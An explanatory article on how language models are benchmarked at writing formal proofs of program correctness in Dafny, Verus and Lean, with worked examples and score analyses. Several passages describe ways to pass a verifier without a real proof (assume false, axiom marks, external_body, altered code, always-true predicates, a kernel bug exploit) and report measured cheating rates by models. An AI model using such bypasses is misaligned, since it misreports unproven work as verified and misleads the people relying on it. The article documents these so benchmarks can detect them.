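# How language models are tested on formal proofs of program correctness, and what syntactic and semantic scores reveal

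## Programs, specifications and proofs

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program does what a written statement of its purpose requires. A test compares the program's result with the expected one for a single input, whereas a proof covers every input that the statement allows. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea back to Alan Turing, but only a tiny fraction of software has ever had such a proof, because proving takes much more human labour than programming.

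Large language models may lower that cost. They already write programs, and researchers now also ask them for specifications and proofs, and have built benchmarks to measure the results. Many of these benchmarks use Dafny, Verus or Lean, tools that check proofs by machine. Such a check comes close to settling whether a proof holds, but it doesn't establish that the specification describes what the program is meant to do. Benchmarks differ a good deal in how thoroughly they test that.

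### Specification, code and proof

A specification is a formal statement of what a program must do. It consists mainly of preconditions, which state what the program may assume about its input, and postconditions, which state what must be true of its output. Dafny marks them with the keywords `requires` and `ensures`. The Dafny tutorial gives the example of a method (roughly, a procedure) that takes two integers x and y and returns x + y as `more` and x − y as `less`. Its postcondition is `less < x < more`. Dafny rejects the method because the postcondition is false when y is zero or negative, but accepts it once the precondition `0 < y` is added. The two clauses form a contract in which the caller must show that y is positive and may then rely on the ordering of the results.

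The proof shows that the code meets the specification. In Dafny and Verus it consists mostly of proof hints, which are extra lines that help the verifier, the tool that checks the program and its proof against the specification. These lines have no effect when the program runs. In Lean the proof is a separate text. The verifier either accepts the program or returns a list of errors. An error can mean that the code conflicts with the specification or that the verifier failed to find a proof of something true. According to the tutorial, telling these cases apart can be difficult.

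### Solvers and kernels

Dafny is a programming language with built-in specifications. According to the Dafny reference manual, its verifier uses Boogie, an intermediate language for verification, and Z3. Z3 is a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which looks for values that make a logical formula true, where the formula may also involve arithmetic or arrays. In verification, the formula describes a counterexample, which is an input that satisfies the preconditions but leads to an output that violates a postcondition. If Z3 proves that no such input exists, the postcondition holds.

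Z3 may also reach no answer. The general problem is undecidable, as Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ALGOVERI*, so the solver can run forever or return "unknown". It can fail to prove even small true claims. In the forum question *assertion violation when verifying max function in dafny*, a programmer called a fully specified maximum method on an array holding 40 and 10, asserted that the result was 40, and got an error. The error came from how Dafny handles quantifiers, the "for all" and "there exists" claims. The solver has to apply such a claim to particular elements to use it, and it may not pick the useful one. A University of Utah course file gets round a similar problem with an assertion that only needs to mention the right array element, labelled in a comment as a hint to the solver.

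Verus applies the same method to Rust, a language for fast, low-level software. *Verus*, by Lattuada, Hance and colleagues, describes a design in which programmers write specifications and proofs in Rust too. The tool sends its formulas to Z3 and needs the same kinds of hints, but it is stricter. Dafny's integers are unbounded, while Rust's have a fixed width, so Verus users must convert between fixed-width and unbounded integers by hand. Zhao and colleagues note that a missing conversion can make a proof fail even when its reasoning is sound.

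In Lean, the user has to write more, first stating correctness as a theorem about the program and then proving it. For a function `largest` on non-empty lists, the theorem could be `largest xs h ∈ xs ∧ ∀ x ∈ xs, x ≤ largest xs h`, which means that the result is in the list and no member of the list exceeds it. Here `h` is the evidence that the list is not empty. The proof is usually a script of tactics, which are commands that each transform the goal into something simpler until nothing remains to be proved. Some tactics automate larger steps, such as settling a piece of arithmetic. All tactics must still produce a complete formal proof, which a small program called the kernel checks.

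These designs differ in what users have to trust. A Dafny or Verus user has to trust the translation into formulas and Z3, which Zhao and colleagues describe as a massive system with a known history of bugs. A Lean user doesn't have to trust the tactics, because if a bug in one produces a faulty proof, the kernel should reject it. The online guide *What is the kernel?* explains that the kernel is also small enough for other developers to write their own and recheck the same proof independently.

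A proof accepted by Lean's kernel may still need further checks, and the Lean reference manual describes a series of increasingly strict ones. Tick marks in the editor show that the kernel has accepted a theorem, but they appear even when a lemma the theorem depends on contains `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. The command `#print axioms` reveals these gaps. For proofs that might be designed to mislead, including AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed, the manual recommends a tool called comparator, which matches the submitted theorem against a trusted copy of the statement, builds the proof in a sandbox and can check it with several kernels.

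The kernel can also have bugs. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which concerns sequences of whole numbers. It contained no `sorry`, but it was invalid because it exploited a kernel bug. According to the developers' account, which skybrian excerpts in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it three days later to a small proof of "False", and a fix went out one hour after the report. The Lean (2026) notes for the repaired version add that the exploit worked even under comparator. In September the developers fixed three more soundness issues, which had been found by AI adversarial testing, according to the Lean (2026) notes for version 4.34.0. An ordinary proof about sorting is unlikely to trigger such a bug by accident, but a system under pressure to get something accepted might exploit one.

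With all three tools, users must trust whatever lies outside the proof. *Lean proved this program correct; then I found a bug*, a post shared on Hacker News by bumbledraven (2026), reports two faults found in a verified program. One was a denial-of-service weakness that no specification covered, and the other was a memory error in the C++ runtime that Lean programs run on.

### The largest element of an array, five times

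A small example shows what the verdicts mean. In plain English, the task is to write a method that returns the largest element of a non-empty array of integers.

**(a) Ill-formed.**

```dafny
method Largest(a: array<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires a.Length > 0
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length ==> a[k] <= m
  ensures exists k :: 0 <= k < a.Length && a[k] == m
{
  m = a[0];
  var i := 1;
  while i < a.Length
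  {
    if a[i] > m { m := a[i]; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The precondition rules out the empty array. The postconditions require that no element exceed the result `m` and that `m` occur in the array (`==>` means "implies"). The method starts with the first element, checks the rest and keeps the largest value so far. It fails because one character is missing. Dafny writes assignment as `:=`, so the line `m = a[0]` does not parse and Dafny never attempts a proof.

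**(b) Well-formed but rejected.** With `m := a[0]`, the text parses and type-checks, and the code correctly returns the largest element of every non-empty array, but Dafny rejects it. The verifier cannot check the loop one iteration at a time, because the number of iterations depends on the input. After the loop, it can assume little more than that the loop condition is false, meaning that `i` has reached the array's length. Nothing in this relates `m` to the array's elements. Z3 can therefore allow a counterexample in which the array holds 3 and 7 while `m` is 0, which violates both postconditions.

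**(c) Accepted through a bypass.** The specification stays as it was, and the body shrinks to two lines:

```dafny
{
  m := 0;
  assume {:axiom} false;
}
```

Dafny reports no errors. The `assume` statement makes the verifier accept a claim without proof, and anything follows from a false claim, including both postconditions. The statement has a legitimate use, since it lets a programmer postpone one part of a proof while working on another. A plain `assume` triggers a warning as a reminder, but the `{:axiom}` mark turns the warning off. Dafny also accepts a lemma without a proof body. Verus' *Calling unverified code from verified code* describes an attribute, `external_body`, that makes the tool accept a function's specification without checking the function's body. Benchmark builders therefore have to search for bypasses themselves. Bursuc and colleagues use a bypass as a placeholder in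 their unsolved Verus tasks, with the body `assume(false); unreached()`, and they scan every answer for bypass patterns before counting it.

**(d) Verified against a weak specification.**

```dafny
method Largest(a: array<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires a.Length > 0
  ensures exists k :: 0 <= k < a.Length && a[k] == m
{
  m := a[0];
}
```

The proof is valid and adds no assumptions. The specification requires only that the result be an element of the array, so the method can return the first one. For an array holding 3 and 7, it returns 3. The opposite omission is just as easy to make. The University of Utah course file specifies its `Max` method only as an upper bound, so a program that returned the largest element plus one would also satisfy the specification, although the code in the file does compute the maximum. A precondition can also weaken a specification. If the method required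 `a.Length < 0`, no array would qualify, and Dafny would accept any body because the claim would be vacuously true.

Such gaps are hard to notice because they don't change the verifier's output. HAMR's *How GUMBO Contracts are Translated to Verus Contracts to Support Formal Verification*, a guide to a toolchain that generates Verus contracts, warns that an incorrect or incomplete contract "verifies just as cleanly as a correct one", so it recommends continuing to test verified components.

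**(e) Verified against the full specification.** The specification and code are those of version (b), and the loop gains three invariants, which are claims that hold on entering the loop and again after every round:

```dafny
  while i < a.Length
    invariant 1 <= i <= a.Length
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> a[k] <= m
    invariant exists k :: 0 <= k < i && a[k] == m
```

The verifier can now reason as in a proof by induction. On entry, `i` is 1 and `m` is `a[0]`, so `m` is the largest element seen so far. Suppose the invariants hold at the start of some round. If `a[i]` exceeds `m`, it also exceeds every earlier element and becomes the new `m`; otherwise `m` stays the same. Either way, the invariants hold for `i + 1`. When the loop ends, `i` is at least `a.Length` because the loop condition failed, and at most `a.Length` by the invariant, so the two are equal. Replacing `i` with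 `a.Length` in the remaining invariants gives the postconditions.

Dafny can prove that the specification now allows only one answer. Debian's *maximum.dfy*, a test file packaged with Dafny, contains a list version of this method and a lemma that any two values meeting the conditions are equal. Dafny proves the lemma unaided. Both values belong to the list and both are upper bounds on it, so neither can exceed the other. (The file's opening comment credits the result to "two preconditions" where it means postconditions.) The same pair of conditions appears in teaching code from the University of Scranton's *SE 504 Spring 2025* (2025). A program in the DafnyBench dataset on Hugging Face returns the position of the largest element instead of its value, so it doesn't need the "exists" clause, because any valid position holds some element.

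### What "syntactic" and "semantic" can mean

Arranged by how far each gets, the versions give a scale.

| Level | What it takes | Who or what can check it | Version that gets no further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-formed | The text parses and type-checks | Parser and type checker | (b), no invariants |
| Accepted | The verifier reports no errors | Verifier | (c), bypass |
| Verified | Accepted, with no step skipped or assumed | Verifier, plus a search for bypasses | (d), weak specification |
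| Faithful | Verified against a specification that matches the request, neither more nor less | No complete mechanical check; people, comparison with a reference, or a language model as judge | (e) reaches this level |

The word "syntactic" can divide the versions in this table in two ways. It can mean well-formed, as it does in VCoT-Bench, a Verus benchmark that Xie and Wang (2026) introduced in *Can LLMs Reason Like Automated Theorem Provers for Rust Verification?* VCoT-Bench measures syntactic accuracy by running Verus with proof checking turned off, and versions (b) to (e) all pass a test of that kind. But one can also call a verifier's whole verdict syntactic, because the tool works on formal text and has no access to the purpose behind it. In that sense, version (d) succeeds syntactically but fails semantically.

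The term "semantic" is used even more loosely. It often refers to the top of the table, a faithful specification. A common test for faithfulness is mutation testing, which deliberately alters programs or outputs and checks that the specification rejects them. The specification in (d) would fail because it accepts a wrong answer such as 3.

Semantic success can also mean that the code uses the intended algorithm. Even a faithful input-output specification does not check whether a program uses the method named in the request. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, bubble sort and merge sort both satisfy a specification of sorting. Similarly, a program that sorts a copy of the array and returns the last entry would satisfy version (e). Zhao and colleagues therefore pass verified programs to a second language model, which judges whether the code follows the description.

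Finally, the word can apply to a single step of the reasoning. VCoT-Bench's semantic accuracy is the share of answers that a language model judges equivalent in meaning to a reference proof step. This requirement differs from verification and is in one respect stricter. For example, the last invariant of version (e) could let `k` range over the whole array, with `k < a.Length` in place of `k < i`. The new invariant is weaker because it no longer confines `m` to the part of the array already visited. The program still verifies, because the invariant holds on entry, is preserved by each iteration and establishes the postcondition. A judge could fairly mark it as different in meaning from the original, so failing to match a reference step is weak evidence of failing to prove the program.

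Each score in the following sections falls on this scale, unless the test concerns an algorithm or a reasoning step.

### Attempts and repairs

Models usually get more than one attempt at a task. A pass rate over several attempts, often written pass@k, counts a task as solved if at least one of k independent attempts succeeds. In a repair round, the model instead gets its failed answer back with the verifier's error messages and revises it. Bursuc and colleagues use repair rounds, allowing five attempts for most tasks. The model fills the holes in a task file, a script looks for bypasses, and the verifier checks the file. Any errors found go into the next prompt.

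A larger budget of attempts can raise a model's score substantially. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025, 15 repair rounds per run. Dafny accepted its answers on 21% of the tasks in an average run, and on 44% when success in any of ten runs counted. If every task had been equally hard for the model, ten runs would have solved about 90%, so its failures must be concentrated on tasks it rarely or never solves.

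An accepted proof is valid however many attempts it took, because the verifier checks only the finished proof, which covers all permitted inputs. By contrast, a program revised until it passes a fixed set of tests may fit those tests and little else. The number of attempts does matter when judging the model, since a lucky fortieth guess shows little about its abilities, and a score that rests on many attempts is therefore poor evidence of understanding. A model can use 15 rounds of error messages to find either the missing invariant or a bypass. If the specification is as weak as the one in version (d), a program that returns `a[0]` passes in the first round.

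## DafnyBench and VeruSAGE-Bench: restoring deleted proofs

Deleting the three invariants from version (e) of the array example gives version (b), in which the code and specification are right but Dafny finds no proof. In several benchmarks, a model receives a verified program with only its proof hints deleted and must write hints that make the program verify again. Any verified program can be turned into a task, and the verifier checks the answers, so nobody has to judge what they mean.

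### DafnyBench

For *DafnyBench*, Loughridge, Ahrenbach and colleagues (2024) prepared 782 Dafny programs in this way. Of these, 556 came from GitHub. The team collected about 15,000 public Dafny files from before the end of 2023 and removed near-duplicates, which left about 5,000. It then discarded files that Dafny did not verify, files without postconditions, and files without assertions or invariants. Another 164 programs came from dafny-synthesis, a set of short Python exercises that GPT-4 had translated into Dafny, and 62 were textbook programs from the Clover benchmark.

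The team deleted every `assert` and `invariant` statement from the code without marking where they had been. Models had to return the whole program with hints restored, though these could differ from the originals. An answer passed if Dafny verified it, it kept all the preconditions and postconditions, and it used neither `assume false` nor `{:verify false}`, an attribute that turns off verification for a method. A model that failed could repair its answer, with up to ten attempts in total.

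Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus had the best score in 2024, with 68%. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o both reached about 60%. Dafny verifies about 27% of the stripped programs without any hints. If Claude 3 Opus passed all of these, it solved about 56% of the rest. A small open model, CodeLlama-7B, scored 28%, so its hints contributed almost nothing. Error messages gave limited help. The best models passed about 54% of the tasks on the first attempt, and their scores had nearly levelled off by the fifth. Success fell as programs grew longer and needed more hint text.

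The rules protected the specification, but a model that returns a whole file can also change the code. *DafnyPro* (Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche, 2026) gives an example in which a model made a loop variable start at `a` instead of `a+1`, and reports that DafnyBench's own checks miss some edits of this kind. Its replacement check uses Dafny's parser to remove the hints from an answer and compares what remains with the original program. The paper also reports that deleting the hints damaged 70 of the 782 programs so that they did not compile, and a model had to repair those files before any hint could help. The early scores therefore include some failures caused by damaged files, and may include some passes that relied on altered code.

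Failures can also have little to do with the program. A model can find the right invariants but still fail because it omits one line that the solver needs. Banerjee and colleagues wrote eight general tips for getting proofs through Dafny. One is to assert the obvious fact that an array's contents equal the slice containing all its elements (`a[..] == a[..a.Length]`). Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, reached 86% within ten attempts with the damaged tasks repaired, superfluous invariants pruned and the tips available. The tips accounted for about ten of those percentage points.

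Bursuc and colleagues reran DafnyBench in 2025, alongside their own benchmark, with the original programs and prompts. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 89% of the 782 tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 passed 85% and xAI's Grok Code 82%. GPT-5 scored 72% on 768 of them, and some other models ran on far fewer. At least one model passed about 96% of the tasks. The best single model's score rose from 68% to 89%. The team reports progress from 68% to 96% in just over a year, but this compares one model's score with the combined result of all the models.

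By June 2026 the best score had reached 92.7%. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) reports this result for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in a loop that allows up to 20 attempts and also gives the model notes on its earlier failures. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached 88.9% in the same loop. With a single attempt, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 68.5% and GPT-5.5 scored 54.6%. GPT-5.5's single-attempt score was about the same as those of the best models of 2024, although the prompts were different. Most of the improvement since then comes from how models use error messages. Retries added about 14 points for Claude 3 Opus in 2024, 24 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 34 for GPT-5.5, though some of the larger gains are due to the better loop.

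AxDafny also checks for more bypasses than the original rules named. A text filter rejects `assume`, `{:axiom}` and `{:extern}`, which marks code that Dafny should trust without checking. A second language model then checks for subtler tricks, such as redefining a predicate so that it is always true. A postcondition like `ensures Sorted(a)` would then look unchanged but require nothing. The filter for specifications only checks that the original clauses are still present, so the second model would have to detect an added `requires false`, which would make the method's claim vacuous.

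### Verus-Bench

*AutoVerus* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first benchmark for Verus proofs, a set of 150 small Rust programs. The team translated 78 from Dafny versions of short Python exercises, 38 from C programs with arrays and loops, and 11 from Clover. The other 23 came mostly from Verus tutorials and libraries. The team left out all 88 programs that Verus could verify without hints, so a model that adds nothing scores zero. Xie and Wang later built VCoT-Bench on this collection.

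AutoVerus imitates the way experts write proofs. A language model, by default OpenAI's GPT-4o, first drafts loop invariants. A series of prompts then corrects common omissions, such as a missing statement about an array's length. If Verus still reports errors, the system picks one and uses a prompt written for that type of error. In up to three runs per task, AutoVerus proved 137 of the 150 programs, whereas repeatedly prompting GPT-4o for up to ten minutes per task proved 67.

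Some of this gain came from ordinary software. On 14 tasks, none of GPT-4o's first drafts was a correct proof, but a merging program assembled one from parts of several drafts. Another routine, which deletes the hints that Verus cannot prove, helped complete 16 proofs. The 91% score therefore measures a combination of model, expert advice and search, and is weak evidence of what GPT-4o could work out alone.

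The anti-cheating check is stricter than DafnyBench's. A tool called Lynette strips the proof hints from the answer and the original, then checks that the remaining Rust code is the same. It also compares the specifications and searches for `assume` and `admit`, which let a program pass without a full proof. Yang and colleagues found that 326 of 2,637 candidate proofs (12%) failed the check. Tidying the code can also break the rules. For example, on one of the C-derived programs, GPT-4 tended to move the first step of a loop to a line before the loop, which makes the invariants easier to state but changes the program.

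Later scores depend heavily on the set-up. In its own comparison, *KVerus* (2026) reports only 87 proofs for AutoVerus, 89 for a plain baseline and 132 for the new KVerus system. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) describes a 32-billion-parameter model trained on 6.9 million machine-written Verus programs and a smaller set of reasoning records. The model solved 83% of Verus-Bench, compared with 76% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, when both had a hundred attempts per task and five rounds of debugging.

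### VeruSAGE-Bench

Proofs about small programs consist largely of loop invariants, but proofs about large systems don't. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues, 2025) has 849 tasks taken from eight verified Rust projects, including an operating system, a memory allocator and a controller for Kubernetes, which manages groups of computers. An average task has 498 lines of specification, compared with eight in Verus-Bench. The experts' proofs average 54 lines, of which only one is a loop invariant.

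A function in such a project depends on definitions spread over many files. Verus can log everything it uses to verify one function, and the team converted each log into a single stand-alone file. They deleted the proof hints and told Verus to trust the specification of every function except the target. This bypass is legitimate here because it limits the task to one proof. The experts had used helper lemmas in 460 tasks. The normal version of these tasks keeps the lemmas' statements but not their proofs, and a harder "no-lemma" version removes both.

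The models ran in two kinds of agent, software that lets a model use tools and act over many steps. The hands-off agent is a general coding assistant with short instructions and access to Verus, its standard library and a cheat checker, and the model decides what to try and when to stop. The hands-on agent extends AutoVerus. Its planner chooses among more than 16 specialised prompts, such as one for induction and one for case analysis, and the run ends after 20 steps or 20 minutes.

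The first version of the study tested four models, and its best combination, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the hands-off agent, verified 81% of the tasks. The "over 80%" on Microsoft's project page, *AutoVerus*, refers to this result. A revised version added Claude Opus 4.5, which reached 94%. The five models in the table came out between April and November 2025. The scores by system are for the hands-off agent.

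| System | Tasks | o4-mini | GPT-5 | Sonnet 4 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anvil library (temporal logic) | 104 | 25% | 77% | 86% | 100% | 100% |
| Anvil controller (Kubernetes) | 63 | 11% | 16% | 24% | 37% | 83% |
| IronKV (key-value store) | 118 | 25% | 62% | 69% | 84% | 96% |
| Memory allocator | 89 | 15% | 60% | 75% | 90% | 94% |
| Node replication | 29 | 48% | 93% | 86% | 100% | 100% |
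| NRKernel (page tables) | 204 | 14% | 39% | 55% | 74% | 91% |
| Atmosphere (operating system) | 157 | 9% | 43% | 62% | 83% | 93% |
| Storage | 63 | 9.5% | 33% | 70% | 78% | 97% |
| Vest (parsers) | 22 | 27% | 64% | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| **All, hands-off** | 849 | 17% | 50% | 64% | 81% | 94% |
| **All, hands-on** | 849 | 41% | 56% | 58% | 67% | not run |

The two OpenAI models did better with the hands-on agent, while the two Sonnet models did better with the hands-off agent. Syntax explains much of the difference. With the hands-off agent, o4-mini's final proof contained syntax errors in 38% of tasks and GPT-5's in 16%, compared with about 1% for either Sonnet model. The hands-on agent supplies a tutorial and prompts for repairing syntax, which the Sonnet models hardly need. It also forces a model to fix one error at a time. On one function from the memory allocator, Sonnet 4.5 needed ten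 such steps and ran out of time, but with the hands-off agent it wrote a 53-line change and finished in two and a half minutes. Readers cannot tell from a pass rate alone whether a model struggled with Verus's syntax or with the proof.

To prevent copying, Yang and colleagues ran each task in a container that held no proofs from the same project. The instructions forbade bypasses and changes to the code or specification, and the agent could run the cheat checker on its own work. Without the checker, Sonnet 4 cheated on 14% of tasks, Sonnet 4.5 on 7% and GPT-5 on 2%. With it, every model's rate fell below 1.5%, and the remaining cases tended to occur when the model could not find a proof. The more capable models did not cheat less in this test, and a benchmark that relied on Verus alone would have overstated the Sonnet models' results most.

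The hardest project was the Anvil controller, where proofs often need an inductive invariant, a claim that, if true now, must still be true after the next step. Suppose a counter starts at 0 and rises by 2 at each step. It never equals 7, but "the counter is not 7" is not an inductive invariant, because a counter at 5 would satisfy it and then become 7. The proof needs a stronger claim, such as "the counter is even", and finding one takes some insight into why the system works. Sonnet 4.5 failed most of these tasks, and the same difficulty accounts for the 17% that Opus 4.5 failed.

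Sonnet 4.5 had other recurring problems. In the storage system, a macro generates some of the definitions, and the model didn't work out what the macro produces. NRKernel deliberately hides many definitions, and proofs must rely on lemmas about them. The model tended to keep trying to see the definitions even though the lemmas were enough.

Writing those lemmas is a large part of an expert's work, because they break a hard proof into manageable pieces. When Yang and colleagues removed the lemma statements, Sonnet 4.5's success rate fell from 71% to 57% on the 460 affected tasks, and Opus 4.5's fell from 92% to 87%. On the Anvil controller, Opus 4.5 proved 41% of the no-lemma tasks, at an average of $96 each. Its 94% on the normal tasks therefore reflects some help from the people who planned the original proofs.

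### What a pass establishes

A proof that passes all these checks is valid, but it is less direct evidence of the model's ability to write proofs, partly because the model may have seen the answer in training. Loughridge and colleagues warned of this in 2024 because most DafnyBench programs were already on GitHub with their hints in place. They then published the complete programs as part of the benchmark, so the risk is greater for models from 2025 and 2026.

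VeruSAGE-Bench partly controls for models having seen the proofs in training. The team received the code of Atmosphere, the operating system, from its developers before its public release, so neither Sonnet 4.5 nor Opus 4.5 could have trained on it. Sonnet 4.5 verified 83% of the Atmosphere tasks and Opus 4.5 verified 93%, almost the same as their overall scores. The lines Sonnet 4.5 added also had a median overlap of 6.5% with the lines experts had added. This rules out only line-by-line copying, because a model could remember an idea and write it differently. The Atmosphere result is therefore better evidence, but Atmosphere is now public and can't serve as a control for newer models.

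Changing the proof language can help control for memorization. The Verus proofs for the VeriContest benchmark have been public since May 2026, and Claude Opus 5.5, which is newer, may have seen them. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026), the model instead had to prove the same 1,325 theorems about Rust code in Lean, where no proofs of them existed, and it proved them all. It might still have remembered a useful invariant from a Verus proof, but it had to write the Lean proofs itself.

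Models also rely heavily on trial and error. Sonnet 4.5 needed just one run of Verus for only 3% of the VeruSAGE-Bench tasks it solved, and one task took 50 runs. Its proofs added a median of 24 lines, compared with nine for the experts' proofs. In one Atmosphere proof, 16 of 21 lines were unnecessary because Verus could derive the goal from a single library lemma. Yang and colleagues conclude that models often guess which intermediate claims might help and run Verus to find out. This is only weak evidence that models lack understanding, because experts also run the verifier repeatedly, and the extra lines mainly show that the model can't predict what the solver can prove unaided.

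As with version (d), a pass doesn't show that the specification is right. *claimcheck* (2026) uses 182 deliberately mismatched variants of the Clover programs, which also supplied 62 of DafnyBench's tasks. In some variants the English description no longer fits the specification, and others change the specification, sometimes along with the code. Dafny verifies all 182, so if a benchmark builder removed the hints from one of them, a model could pass by restoring the proof. Other specifications are nearly trivial. One Clover program in DafnyBench computes `x*3`, and its postcondition requires the result to equal `3*x`.

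Restoring hints does not show that a model could have written the program. Breen and colleagues also gave AxDafny 250 competition problems with a specification but no code, and it produced verified programs for 56% of them. They then ran the 127 verified programs for easy and medium problems on the competition's tests. Only 38 passed. The other 89 ran out of time or memory, and none failed by giving a wrong answer. The proofs established that the programs met their specifications, which did not cover speed.

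Some of the best evidence of understanding comes from work that no benchmark scored. Parts of Atmosphere still lacked proofs, and Yang and colleagues gave these to Sonnet 4.5. It completed 23 of 25 unfinished functions and, in a separate file, all ten unproved lemmas. Five lemmas in that file had specifications that needed correcting. According to one, removing the first element of any non-empty sequence always leaves a sequence that doesn't contain that element's value. After Verus had rejected several attempts, the model found that [1, 1] was a counterexample and proposed requiring that the sequence have no duplicates. The human experts confirmed all five corrections. VeruSAGE-Bench's cheat checker would have rejected any such correction, because the benchmark's rules forbid changes to the specification.

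## VCoT-Bench: separate scores for syntax and meaning

In a pass rate, a proof that a model wrote in one go counts the same as one that took fifty runs of Verus. Xie and Wang argue that pass-or-fail scoring can't distinguish a model that builds a sound chain of deductions from one that finds hints the solver happens to accept. Their benchmark, VCoT-Bench, tests whether a model can restore steps deleted from proofs whose reasoning is written out. "VCoT" is short for "verification chain of thought", after the step-by-step reasoning that language models often write before they answer.

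An ordinary Verus program contains its author's hints but no such chain, because Z3 works out the rest without showing the steps. To build the benchmark, the two researchers first had to make Z3's reasoning readable.

### From a solver's proof to readable steps

Z3 can print its proofs, but hardly anyone could follow one. The paper's main example is a function that replaces the last element of one list with all the elements of another, so that [1, 2, 3] and [8, 9] give [1, 2, 8, 9]. One loop copies all but the last element of the first list, and a second loop appends the other list. The Verus proof needs one assertion and invariants for both loops. Z3's proof is 10,003 lines long, and about 82% of it is low-level reasoning, including lines proving that an expression equals itself.

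VCoT-Lift, the conversion tool, uses language models because Z3's tiny steps don't correspond to Verus steps in any fixed way. It works in four stages.

1. **Transforming.** A model reads the program and the entire Z3 proof, then writes assertions and lemmas in Verus that express the same reasoning. To direct its attention, Xie and Wang rank Z3's 36 proof rules by how often they carry a step worth stating. The eight top rules include modus ponens (from P and "P implies Q", conclude Q) and the rule that applies a "for all" claim to a particular value. The bottom 16 include the rule that x equals x.
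2. **Checking.** Five further model-based checkers each take one group of top-ranked rules and try to match every Z3 step in it to a step in the Verus text. They ignore trivial steps, such as `index < index + 1`, and steps that repeat something already established. If a checker finds a gap, the first model redoes the whole conversion. It learns only that the proof is incomplete, because a checker sees just part of the proof and its advice could mislead. The list example took three rounds.
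3. **Pruning.** Another model removes steps that Verus doesn't need to have spelled out, and has to justify each removal. For example, Z3 may record that 2 is not 0 when a program computes a remainder modulo 2.
4. **Repairing.** Verus checks the program with its new steps, and a model uses the error messages to correct them until the program verifies. In the list example, this stage changed `index` to `index as int`. The variable has a fixed width, whereas the function that takes part of a sequence expects an unbounded integer.

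The finished proof of the list example has 82 additional lines, including a lemma that the part of a sequence from its start to its end is the whole sequence. Other steps connect the two loops. After the first loop, the output equals the first list without its last element, but the second loop's invariant describes it as that shortened list followed by part of the second list. The proof adds an empty part of the second list to make the two descriptions match.

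Xie and Wang converted all 150 programs in Verus-Bench, the collection of small programs built for AutoVerus. The proofs became 6.5 times as long on average and gained about 15 assertions each. The number of loop invariants rose by only 2%, which makes sense because the programmer supplies the invariants and Z3 only has to check them.

The last stage ensures that Verus accepts the program with the new steps added. It can't ensure that these steps follow Z3's proof, because only language models compare the two. Z3's proof is also just one of many possible proofs. The result is therefore a valid and detailed proof of the program, but other proofs could be equally correct.

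### Tasks and scores

The benchmark deletes whole blocks. A block is one lemma, all the invariants of one loop, or all the assertions between two lines of executable code. The 1,988 tasks vary in the share, type or position of the missing blocks.

| What varies | Missing blocks | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Share | From one block to all of them, chosen at random | 1,159 |
| Type | All invariants (147 tasks), all assertions (146) or all lemmas (146) | 439 |
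| Position | The first, middle or last third of the proof (130 tasks each) | 390 |

VCoT-Bench tested ten models, and one of them, the small open model Qwen 3, ran both with and without extended "thinking". The newest was Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, from February 2026. In the main results, each model had one attempt, with no worked examples or access to Verus.

Syntactic accuracy measures only whether an answer is well-formed, including its types, so leaving out `as int` counts as an error. For semantic accuracy, an LLM judge, GPT-5 mini, decides whether the answer means the same as the deleted steps.

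To choose the judge, Xie and Wang labelled every model's answers to 100 tasks themselves and compared the verdicts of eight candidate judges with their labels. GPT-5 mini agreed with them most often, 92.7% of the time. It accepted about 7% of the answers they had rejected, and it was no more lenient towards models from OpenAI, its developer. Its agreement was lowest, at 86%, on answers it had written itself.

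In the same comparison, GPT-5.2 agreed with the researchers only 83% of the time. In every disagreement, it rejected an answer that they considered equivalent. With GPT-5.2 as judge, the semantic scores would probably have been lower for the same answers.

Overall accuracy combines the two scores. An answer earns 1 point if it is right in both respects, 0.5 if only its meaning is right, 0.25 if it is only well-formed, and 0 otherwise. The total is divided by the number of tasks. The chosen weights favour meaning, but they can also reward empty answers. A model that left every gap for assertions empty would normally still produce well-formed programs and so score 25%. Four of the eleven configurations scored less than that on assertions, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 23%.

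### How often an answer is right in both respects

The published tables give the three scores separately and don't say how often an answer was right in both respects. That number follows from the formula. Let A be the overall score, S the number of answers with the right meaning and Y the number of well-formed answers, with A also expressed as a number of tasks. If B answers are right in both respects, then S − B are right only in meaning and Y − B are only well-formed, so

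A = B + 0.5(S − B) + 0.25(Y − B) = 0.25B + 0.5S + 0.25Y,

which gives B = 4A − 2S − Y.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, scored 68.71% overall on the 147 invariant tasks, which is 101 points. Its semantic accuracy of 59.18% corresponds to 87 answers and its syntactic accuracy of 97.96% to 144. So B is 404 − 174 − 144, or 86. Rounding does not make this result uncertain, because the counts must be whole numbers and the tables give percentages to two decimal places. Xie and Wang do not publish the counts; the following table applies the same arithmetic to four models.

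| Missing steps | Model | Both right | Meaning only | Syntax only | Neither | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invariants (147) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86 | 1 | 58 | 2 | 68.7% |
| | GPT-5.2 | 49 | 43 | 38 | 17 | 54.4% |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72 | 2 | 73 | 0 | 62.1% |
| | GPT-5 mini | 4 | 54 | 14 | 75 | 23.5% |
| Assertions (146) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37 | 21 | 41 | 47 | 39.6% |
| | GPT-5.2 | 16 | 66 | 4 | 60 | 34.2% |
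| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 12 | 62 | 60 | 22.9% |
| | GPT-5 mini | 4 | 88 | 0 | 54 | 32.9% |
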